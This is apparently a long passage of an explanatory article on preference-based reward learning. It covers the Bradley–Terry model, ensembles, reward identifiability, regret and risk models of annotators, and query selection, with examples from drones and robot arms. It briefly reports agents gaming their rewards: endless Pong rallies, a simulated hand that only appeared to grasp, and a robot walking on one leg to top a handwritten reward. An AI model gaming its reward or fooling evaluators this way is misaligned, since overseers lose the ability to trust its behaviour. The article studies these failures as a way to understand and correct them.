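The researchers taught two more behaviours in the same way. Half-Cheetah, a robot with two legs, learned to move forwards on one leg after 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned to drive level with other cars after about 1,300 queries, although changes in the background confused it. The game's score rewards passing other cars, so the agent must have learned its goal from the answers to the queries.

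### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The researchers then removed parts of the procedure one at a time. They used the program's answers for these tests, so the results show how the parts work with accurate answers but provide little information about human error.

Replacing clips with single frames in the robot tasks made the results much worse for the same number of answers. In another test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information. This was probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for the model to predict. Neither version was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign. In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better than favouring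 pairs about which the reward model was uncertain.

One test collected all the answers at the beginning of training. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. An agent trained only on these early answers sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

An untrained agent misses the ball constantly and seldom scores, so the reward model probably learned much more from its clips about losing points than about winning them. The agent then learned to return every ball and reached situations that no answer had covered. Leike and colleagues explain that a reward model can overestimate the reward in such situations, and that the agent then learns to seek them out. The early answers were all correct, but they judged behaviour that the agent no longer showed.

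Collecting answers throughout training corrects this error, because the endless rallies appear in the next batch of clips and the annotator prefers any clip in which the agent scores. This only works if the annotator can see the problem. In the same project, evaluators believed a simulated hand had grasped an object when it only appeared to.

### From simulation to a real drone

The 2017 experiments all ran in simulation, where falls do no damage. Early exploration is riskier on a real machine. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) credit PEBBLE, a method from 2021, with making the procedure more efficient. Its agent first explores without feedback, so that the first clips show more varied behaviour. It also keeps its past experience and recalculates the rewards for it whenever the reward model changes.

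Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, avoided the danger by training a policy in a simulator to fly continuous vertical loops. One annotator compared 1.25-second clips and could answer "I can't tell". Of 1,064 pairs, 1,000 produced a usable answer, and training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. With the same settings and a new set of human answers, the researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

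The basic cycle is the same as in 2017, but several parts are new. Before the first question, the drone earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, as in PEBBLE. Five neural networks predict the reward, and their disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. The drone gets a bonus for going where they disagree, and before each update the program resets whichever network predicted the newest answers worst. At the end, the annotator picks the final policy by eye from the versions saved during training, since there is no score for comparing them.

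The evidence for these additions is weak. In tests where a program gave 1,000 answers, the new method reached 88% of the score of an agent trained on a handwritten reward, while a more standard version reached 55%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which differed widely. The standard version also completed the loops on the real drone.

Excluding ties, the annotator's answers agreed with the handwritten reward on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random answers. The annotator had written that reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent answers. They could have measured this inconsistency by showing the annotator some pairs twice.

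Some tasks, such as folding clothes, are hard to simulate accurately. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected their data on a physical robot arm. The 2017 style of reinforcement learning needs far too much practice for a real arm, so their policy instead learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, each labelled with its predicted rewards. The user then asks it for behaviour with high rewards. In three of the four tasks, training started with 100 to 148 demonstrations, so this method does not replace demonstrations entirely.

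The questions also changed, with annotators comparing two complete attempts separately on qualities such as speed, care and hygiene. In one task, they named the qualities themselves. A vision-language model fine-tuned on these answers gave a reward for each quality. With 239 to 325 pairs of videos per task, the arm succeeded 75% of the time on average. When annotators gave one overall preference per pair, it succeeded 34% of the time, even though they compared several times as many pairs to make up for the simpler question.

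Putting toast on a plate shows why the single question did so badly. In one attempt the arm might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators would find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, though they could easily say which is cleaner. Their criteria also changed as the arm got better at folding shorts. At first they judged whether each fold happened at all, and later whether the fabric was wrinkled.

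## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

An annotator chooses between two clips, but the agent needs a numerical reward for every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* inferred these rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from pairwise choices. The model assumes that the probability of preferring one clip is an increasing logistic function of its total reward minus the other clip's.

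The calculation starts with the rewards that the reward model predicts. If $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ is the prediction for the observation and action at step $t$, the total for a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\hat{R}(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$$

The difference between the two totals gives the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1:

$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(\sigma^1) - \hat{R}(\sigma^2))}}$$

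Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each answer, this is the negative natural logarithm of the model's probability for the annotator's choice. For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, and it is lowest when the totals are equal.

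Suppose the model predicts totals of 2.0 and 1.0 for two clips of the table-cleaning arm. The difference is 1, so the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The last column of the table adds the assumption from the 2017 experiments that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$.

| Annotator's answer | Loss | Loss, assuming 10% random answers |
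|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |

Each answer raises the preferred clip's total and lowers the other's. Without the 10% assumption, the adjustment is proportional to 0.269 if the annotator agrees with the model's prediction here and 0.731 if not, so answers that the model gave a lower probability change it more. Every step in a clip gets the same adjustment, so if the arm breaks a glass halfway through a rejected clip, the harmless movements around the accident lose reward too. Their reward recovers only because similar movements also appear in clips that people prefer.

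The 10% assumption matters most when the totals are far apart. With a difference of 10, the basic formula gives an annotator about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking the worse clip, so one careless click adds a loss of 10. But people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. The assumption keeps every probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the loss from any answer to 3.0. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, likewise warns that ignoring annotators' irrationality can lead to poor inferences.

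### Ensembles, regularisation and normalisation

A neural network can memorise 700 answers without learning what they have in common. The 2017 team therefore trained an ensemble of three networks and averaged their predictions. Each network learned from a different random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. Averaging reduces the effect of any quirk that one network picks up from its sample.

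The researchers also held out about 37% of the answers for each network and compared its loss on these with its loss on the answers it had trained on. If the held-out loss was more than 1.5 times the training loss, the network was probably memorising, so they increased a penalty on the squares of its weights. If the ratio fell below 1.1, they relaxed the penalty. With a training loss of 0.40, for example, they would aim for a held-out loss between 0.44 and 0.60.

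The penalty also limits the size of the rewards. When the annotator agrees with the model, the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.127 as the difference in reward grows from 1 to 2, and to 0.007 at a difference of 5. If no answers contradict each other, a flexible network can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its rewards. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) limits their size more directly by penalising the square of the predicted reward.

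Two networks in the ensemble can rank clips equally well even if one produces rewards ten times as large, and that network would dominate a simple average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) therefore normalises each network's rewards separately before averaging them.

It is hard to say how much the ensemble helped. Measuring disagreement between predictions requires more than one network, so when the researchers tested a single network, they also had to choose pairs at random. The test therefore mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of choosing different pairs.

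### What comparisons cannot determine

Even unlimited answers can leave the reward open. If both clips have $k$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step adds $kc$ to both totals, and the difference stays the same. The agent's behaviour may not. Suppose an episode ends when the table is clean, and the intended reward is $-1$ per step plus 10 for finishing:

| Behaviour | Intended reward | With 2 added to every step |
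|---|---|---|
| Four-step clip that ends with a clean table | 6 | 14 |
| Four-step clip in which nothing gets clean | −4 | 4 |
| Difference between these clips | 10 | 10 |
| Whole episode, finished in 5 steps | 5 | 15 |
| Whole episode, finished in 20 steps | −10 | 30 |

Both rewards predict the same answers. Under the intended reward the arm should finish quickly, but under the other it earns more the longer it leaves the last crumb on the table. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in its experiments, where the usual method performed catastrophically without a workaround. Normalisation does not solve the problem, because it only sets a constant to suit the learning algorithm.

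If every episode lasts equally long, the constant is harmless. The 2017 experiments removed early endings to avoid giving the agent hints, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant is part of why fixed lengths are so common. Comparing clips of different lengths can also reveal the constant, since it adds $2c$ to the difference in total reward between a five-step clip and a three-step clip. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the issue by giving the reward to a whole trajectory instead of to each step, so a constant raises every trajectory's reward equally and does not change their ranking.

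The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. A more general version of the formula multiplies the difference in totals by a number $\beta$ for the annotator's consistency. Someone who picks clip 1 in 73% of similar pairs might see a difference of 1 and answer with $\beta = 1$, or see a difference of 10 and answer much more carelessly, with $\beta = 0.1$. The answers look the same in both cases. The scale does not affect which policy is best if the learned reward is the only one. But if a programmer adds a penalty of 1 for jerky movements, the penalty counts ten times as much in the first case as in the second.

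A third ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a number for each state $s$, such as the share of the table that is clean, set to zero in states where the episode ends. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma = 1$, the additions along a trajectory cancel except for $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. Every complete episode from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy does not change. Comparisons of such episodes can't detect the shaping. Comparisons of short clips can, because clips usually begin and end at different levels of progress.

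*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of data would leave undetermined even with infinitely many samples. Its results for comparisons assume people judge by total reward. "Noisy" means that people's mistakes follow the formula above with a fixed, known $\beta$.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
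|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start, and rewards for events the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
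| A policy that takes every optimal action | Everything except which actions are best |

Surprisingly, noisy answers determine more about the reward function than perfect ones, as an example from Knox and colleagues shows. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 but worse if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent annotator ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the answers are the same whichever action is better. A noisy annotator makes fewer mistakes when the prize is larger, so its size can be inferred from the rate of mistakes.

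In practice this information can be very hard to get. With $\beta = 1$, the annotator would wrongly rank the safe outcome above the win about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the annotator would choose the win 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% if it is 9, and a few thousand answers could distinguish these rates. The calculation works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed curve. If they are careless about some kinds of clip and careful about others, the fitted differences in reward will be too small for the clips they judge carelessly.

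Skalse and colleagues also examined what happens when an agent uses a learned reward in a new environment. Suppose a wipe has an even chance of removing a stain or smearing it. A reward of 2 for removing and 0 for smearing averages 1 per wipe, and so does a reward of 0 for removing and 2 for smearing. Both lead to the same policy, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. If a better cloth removes the stain 90% of the time, the first reward averages 1.8 per wipe and the second 0.2, and the second may teach the arm to stop wiping. Noisy comparisons of clips can distinguish these two rewards, because the annotator sees whether the stain is gone. But they provide no information about events that never occur in training, such as a glass breaking in a simulator where glasses are unbreakable.

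### Other feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the same formula to most other kinds of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $C$, which the person may never see written down. A reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or a sentence, so a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of the person's choice is

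$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward of the behaviour, averaged over trajectories if an option stands for several. When the options are two clips, this is again the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
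| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The arm's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving the robot alone | Staying still from then on, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of the trajectories that fit the words |
| Approval or disapproval | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

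The options a person didn't choose are also evidence of what they want. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "avoid the water", but a person who wanted that would probably have said "stay". Suppose these are the only two instructions, and that "avoid the water" allows the robot either to stand still or to cross by a bridge. If standing still is worth 2 and crossing is worth 0, "stay" earns 2 and "avoid the water" averages 1, so with $\beta = 1$ the person says "avoid the water" with probability 0.269. If crossing is worth 2 and standing still is worth 0, the probability is 0.731. Hearing "avoid the water" therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the robot to cross rather than stand still by 2.7.

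Because all these types of feedback share one formula, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each type. It can also work out which type to ask for next. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later, which is the order Bıyık and colleagues recommend.

The weak point is the set of options the person chose from, which the robot's designers have to guess for every kind of feedback except comparisons. A person steering an arm from a keyboard may manage only clumsy, roundabout paths. If the robot assumes every smooth path was available, it will infer that the person likes detours. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person can produce a worse reward than one a designer would write by hand. Comparisons avoid guessing the options because both are on the screen,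 but their formula still assumes something about how people score a clip.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

The standard formula, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return model, assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. They propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they measure by its regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The regret of a clip is the reward that its actions give up:

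$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The two accounts give different probabilities of preferring clip 1:

$$P_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}} \qquad P_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start four steps away. In clip 1 the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip 2 it takes two steps away. Both clips total $-2$, so the standard formula predicts an even split. Clip 1's regret is 0. Clip 2 leaves the robot six steps from the goal, so it would need at least eight steps in total instead of four. Its regret is therefore $8 - 4 = 4$, and the regret-based probability of preferring clip 1 is 0.982. Knox and colleagues also describe one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but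 has not yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard formula predicts a preference for the first car, because only the second has lost points so far.

To see which account fits people better, they taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2. After filtering out people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. They measured the average cross-entropy loss of each account on answers it had not been fitted to:

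| Account of people's answers | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits better than summed reward, though neither predicts single answers well. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 54% for the actual answer with summed reward and 57% with regret. Ties lower both figures, because no formula of this kind can get a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

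The choice of formula made the most difference when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted with the summed-reward formula, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward formula, because without them it did worse than random behaviour.

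The experiment used one simple game whose rules the participants had learned as dollar values, so it shows how people apply a reward they already know. A user judging a backflip has no such list of values. The regret formula is also harder to use, because the algorithm must estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward it considers.

Using the standard formula on people who judge by regret may do less damage than it seems. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch, in which the fitted number for each step is the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, rather than the reward. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the true reward plus potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the measure of progress. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that maximising the optimal advantage leads to the same best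 policy as maximising the true reward. But the constant is still undetermined, so an agent that can choose how long an episode lasts may still learn to prolong it.

### Beliefs, wording and risk

The regret formula assumes that annotators can recognise optimal behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which an annotator can't, because they are wrong about the environment. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot goes left. An algorithm that is given the real grid, and assumes the person's beliefs match it, infers a large reward on the left.

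Marklund and Van Roy instead add the reward in the clip to the future reward that the person expects after it, whether or not that expectation is correct. They call this sum the bootstrapped return. The learning algorithm fits the reward and the expectation separately, so it can attribute the preference for going left to a mistaken belief. In chess, it could learn that a player likes capturing the queen only as a way to win. However, their proof assumes that people expect the effects of a clip to wear off eventually, and people would be unlikely to expect that of a lasting effect such as a broken glass.

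Their evidence that people look ahead is weaker than their theory. They cite the 2017 finding that learned rewards anticipated later success as a sign that people's choices do too. But the agents behind that finding learned from the answers of a program that compared only the reward within each clip. The delivery-game data are better evidence, because the clips' start and end states affected people's answers even when the difference in summed reward was the same.

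In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out that people may not know the best policy but can often guess what the agent on screen will do next. Their formula adds that expected future to the summed reward. It also lets them skip the reward model. They collect several judgements of each pair and convert the share of votes into a difference, so a 73% majority means a difference of about 1. They then use these differences to update the policy.

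| Score for a clip | Formula | What the annotator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | $\sum r$ | What happens in the clip |
| Negative regret | $\sum (Q^* - V^*)$ | How close each action is to the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum r + V$ | What they believe will happen next |
| SP3O | $\sum r$ plus the agent's expected future reward | How this agent will carry on |

Another option is to keep the formula and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards the displayed number, but in practice nobody has these numbers. Training people to use either measure also worked in the same game. In a new game, only the training in summed reward still had a clear effect on their answers,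 possibly because calculating regret had tired them out.

The easiest change is to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on the answers, though the rewards learned from them led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Each of these groups had only nine people. Answers that fit the formula better do not guarantee a better reward. People trained to judge by summed reward in the original game did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their answers performed worse than those from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the parts of the reward function that summed-reward comparisons cannot determine.

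The distinction matters less for most language models, because annotators usually compare complete responses and training treats each response as a single step. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still proposes using regret for these models, on the grounds that people judge a response against the better one they can imagine.

All these formulas either average over uncertain outcomes or consider only what happened, but people often give extra weight to rare disasters. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. They put cumulative prospect theory, a model of risk-sensitive choice from behavioural economics, inside the Bradley–Terry formula. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, this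 recovered substantially better reward functions than the usual averaging.

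## Learning more from each question

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so choosing the pairs of clips carefully seems worthwhile, but in practice it doesn't always work better than choosing them at random.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) chooses pairs of clips by ensemble disagreement. The program draws ten times as many pairs as the annotator will see, and each of the three networks in the ensemble predicts which clip the annotator will prefer. The annotator then gets the pairs on which the predictions vary most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures this disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of networks that predict the annotator will prefer clip 1. With three networks, a unanimous prediction scores 0 and a two-to-one split scores $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3}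 \approx 0.22$.

The 2017 team called this method a crude approximation, and random choice sometimes beat it. Later results are also mixed. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that choosing uncertain pairs helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference for two simpler robots. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports a benefit in some robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and none in others. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), choosing pairs by disagreement made the new method do so badly on two of 12 tasks that random choice looked better overall.

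One reason is that the networks need some training before their disagreement is informative. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing questions by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on a simulated running robot, but the advantage was largest when the ensemble started with 50 answers. With 25, the networks probably could not estimate their uncertainty, and with 100 the reward model was already good. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from picking uncertain pairs. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more than which clips it showed.

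Researchers also disagree about whether active selection helps with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random choice, using equal numbers of labels, and found random choice hard to beat. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that active selection of response pairs produced significantly stronger reward models, but its baseline was fixed rules for pairing responses. Anyone who builds a selection method should therefore test it against random pairs, which take no effort to choose.

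### Information gain

Disagreement and similar measures can be high either because the program doesn't know what the person wants or because the person can't choose between the clips. For example, one method that Lee and colleagues tested picks pairs for which the predicted probability that the person prefers one clip is closest to 50%. Two identical clips get exactly 50%, so they would count as an ideal question, although the answer is worthless. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal, an established way for robots to choose questions, has the same flaw.

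They recommend information gain instead, which subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $w$ is a candidate reward. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's reward, averaged over the candidates. Suppose the robot is considering eight equally likely rewards:

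| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidates favour each clip; no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four candidates favour each clip; one answer in ten is wrong | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Six candidates favour clip 1; no mistakes | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| All eight favour clip 1; one answer in ten is wrong | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| The clips are identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |

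In the first row, the answer eliminates four of the eight candidates. In the second, it eliminates none, but the four that fit the answer now together have 90% of the probability. A mistake rate of one in ten therefore reduces the information from the answer by almost half.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would divide the range in half, but nobody could feel the difference. If the owner prefers whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 22 and 28 divides the range at the same point and is much easier to make. Selecting questions by information gain favours the easier one without any extra rule, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts near-random answers when two options are almost equally good.

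The advantage of information gain over volume removal also appeared with people. Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers. Adding an "about equal" button improved volume removal, but information gain still learned faster in simulation.

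Calculating information gain requires a probability for every candidate reward. This is manageable for a weighted sum of four features but hard for a neural network with thousands of weights, so deep-learning methods use an ensemble instead. Information gain also gives equal weight to all information about the reward, whether or not it affects the agent's behaviour. For example, an answer might settle how much a person dislikes noise even though every sensible policy is quiet. Ideally, the program would ask the question that most improves the agent's behaviour, but Lee and colleagues point out that this is intractable because the program would have to work out the policy resulting from each possible answer.

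### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

Information gain also depends on what the robot believes before it asks. A person demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may focus on the laptop and forget the people nearby. A robot that trusts these demonstrations equally in every respect may become confident that distance from people doesn't matter, and it then has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

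Merker and colleagues deal with this by editing the robot's beliefs before the first question. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot starts with an estimate of each weight from the demonstrations. Using a method from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), it looks at the variance in the demonstrations to find the features that the person neglected. A language model reads the task description and judges which features are probably irrelevant. The robot then treats the three groups differently:

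| Feature | Diagnosis | What the robot does with its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Well taught | Keeps it |
| Distance from the person | Neglected | Discards it and starts with no preference for any weight |
| Distance from an apple on the table | Irrelevant | Holds the weight close to zero |

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the person, so maximizing information gain automatically selects clips that differ in how close the arm comes to the person. The robot can also introduce each question by naming the neglected feature and asking the person to focus on it.

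In simulation, the researchers tested 20 combinations of features neglected in the demonstrations, using two scenes, one with a stove and one with a coffee cup. They measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that scored highest under each learned reward. The edited beliefs beat the standard method, which also used information gain, by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the neglected features were the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide than this best case to what a user should expect.

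The method depends on a correct diagnosis. When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage. The robot also needs a list of features, and it cannot ask about features missing from that list.

The 12 participants in the user study answered questions with and without the edited beliefs, and with and without the explanations. Each change significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But the researchers told participants the four goals of the task and gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The study therefore shows that people can give useful answers to such questions when the robot has correctly identified what it is missing,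 but it did not measure how often the robot would do so.

Explanations worked less well in simulation than with real people. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse. The likely reason is that a simulated person can easily weigh four features at once, so directing its attention only removes information. Real people find this hard, so a hint about where to look can help them enough to make up for the information it leaves out.

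### Giving the agent a head start

Another way to save answers is to let the agent learn more without them. PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, starts with exploration, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state that the agent has already visited, so the reward is higher when the agent is far from familiar states. The first clips then differ enough for an annotator to prefer one.

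PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for past experience, which the learning algorithms of 2017 mostly discarded. One new answer can therefore correct what the agent learns from everything it has done. In tests on the four-legged robot, this relabelling significantly improved performance, and exploration improved it further.

With 1,400 answers from a program, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Even with 2,100 answers, the researchers' version of the 2017 method fell short of its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also answered questions themselves, in sessions of at most an hour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 of these human answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and the four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. A separate 200 answers corrected reward hacking by a two-legged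 robot, which had earned the top score on a handwritten reward by walking on one leg.

The backflip experiments were not a controlled comparison, and the people answering the questions knew the method well. Still, the drop from 900 questions to 50 is too large for annotator skill alone to explain.

Often somebody can also write a rough reward, even if nobody can write a good one. For the table-cleaning arm, it might be the negative distance between the cloth and the nearest crumb. Cao and colleagues keep such a reward, $r^0$, and use comparisons to learn only a correction, $r'$:

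$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

With the rough reward, the arm reaches the crumbs early on, and comparisons can then teach it to go around the glass. A language model can write the rough reward too, or a program can infer it from demonstrations.

In their standard robot-arm tests, a program gave 5,000 answers, 50 at a time. When the researchers cut each batch to five, or 500 answers in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With a rough reward from a person or a language model, it stayed at 85% or more. Rewards inferred from demonstrations helped less with such small batches, because they gave poor guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Without the correction, the rough rewards reached at most 60% success.

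The method reached 100% success in one task even when the researchers reversed the sign of the rough reward. The correction network receives the rough reward as an input, so it can learn that lower is better. However, the correction always stays between -1 and 1, while the researchers scale the rough reward to a standard deviation of 1. If the rough reward is several standard deviations too high in some rare situation, comparisons cannot fully cancel the error.

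Data from other tasks can also reduce the number of answers people need to give. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* trains the reward model on earlier tasks, then adapts it to the new one. With a twentieth of the feedback, this method performed about as well as PEBBLE. But it requires existing data on related tasks, and the effort of collecting that data is easy to overlook.

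*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose initial training needs only recordings of behaviour, with no rewards attached. The program learns which situations tend to follow from each action, as well as a policy that can pursue many different goals, each represented by a list of at most a few hundred numbers. Comparisons are then needed only to identify the right list, and further training adjusts the rest of the system around it. On a simulated four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. The method did badly when the recordings rarely showed the relevant behaviour. In one navigation task, it scored about 6 when the goal was in a corner that the recordings seldom reached, compared with more than 590 for each of the other three corners.

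| What the agent has before the first answer | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (2017) | 900, from a person | Backflip |
| Unsupervised exploration (PEBBLE) | 50, from a person | Backflip |
| A rough reward | 500 instead of 5,000, from a program | At least 85% success |
| Training on earlier tasks | One twentieth of PEBBLE's | About the same as PEBBLE |
| Training on recordings without rewards | 200 instead of 2,000, from a program | About 10% lower performance |

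The methods were tested on different tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Most of the answers also came from programs, which never get tired or confused, so the savings would probably be smaller with human answers.

### Asking for the reason

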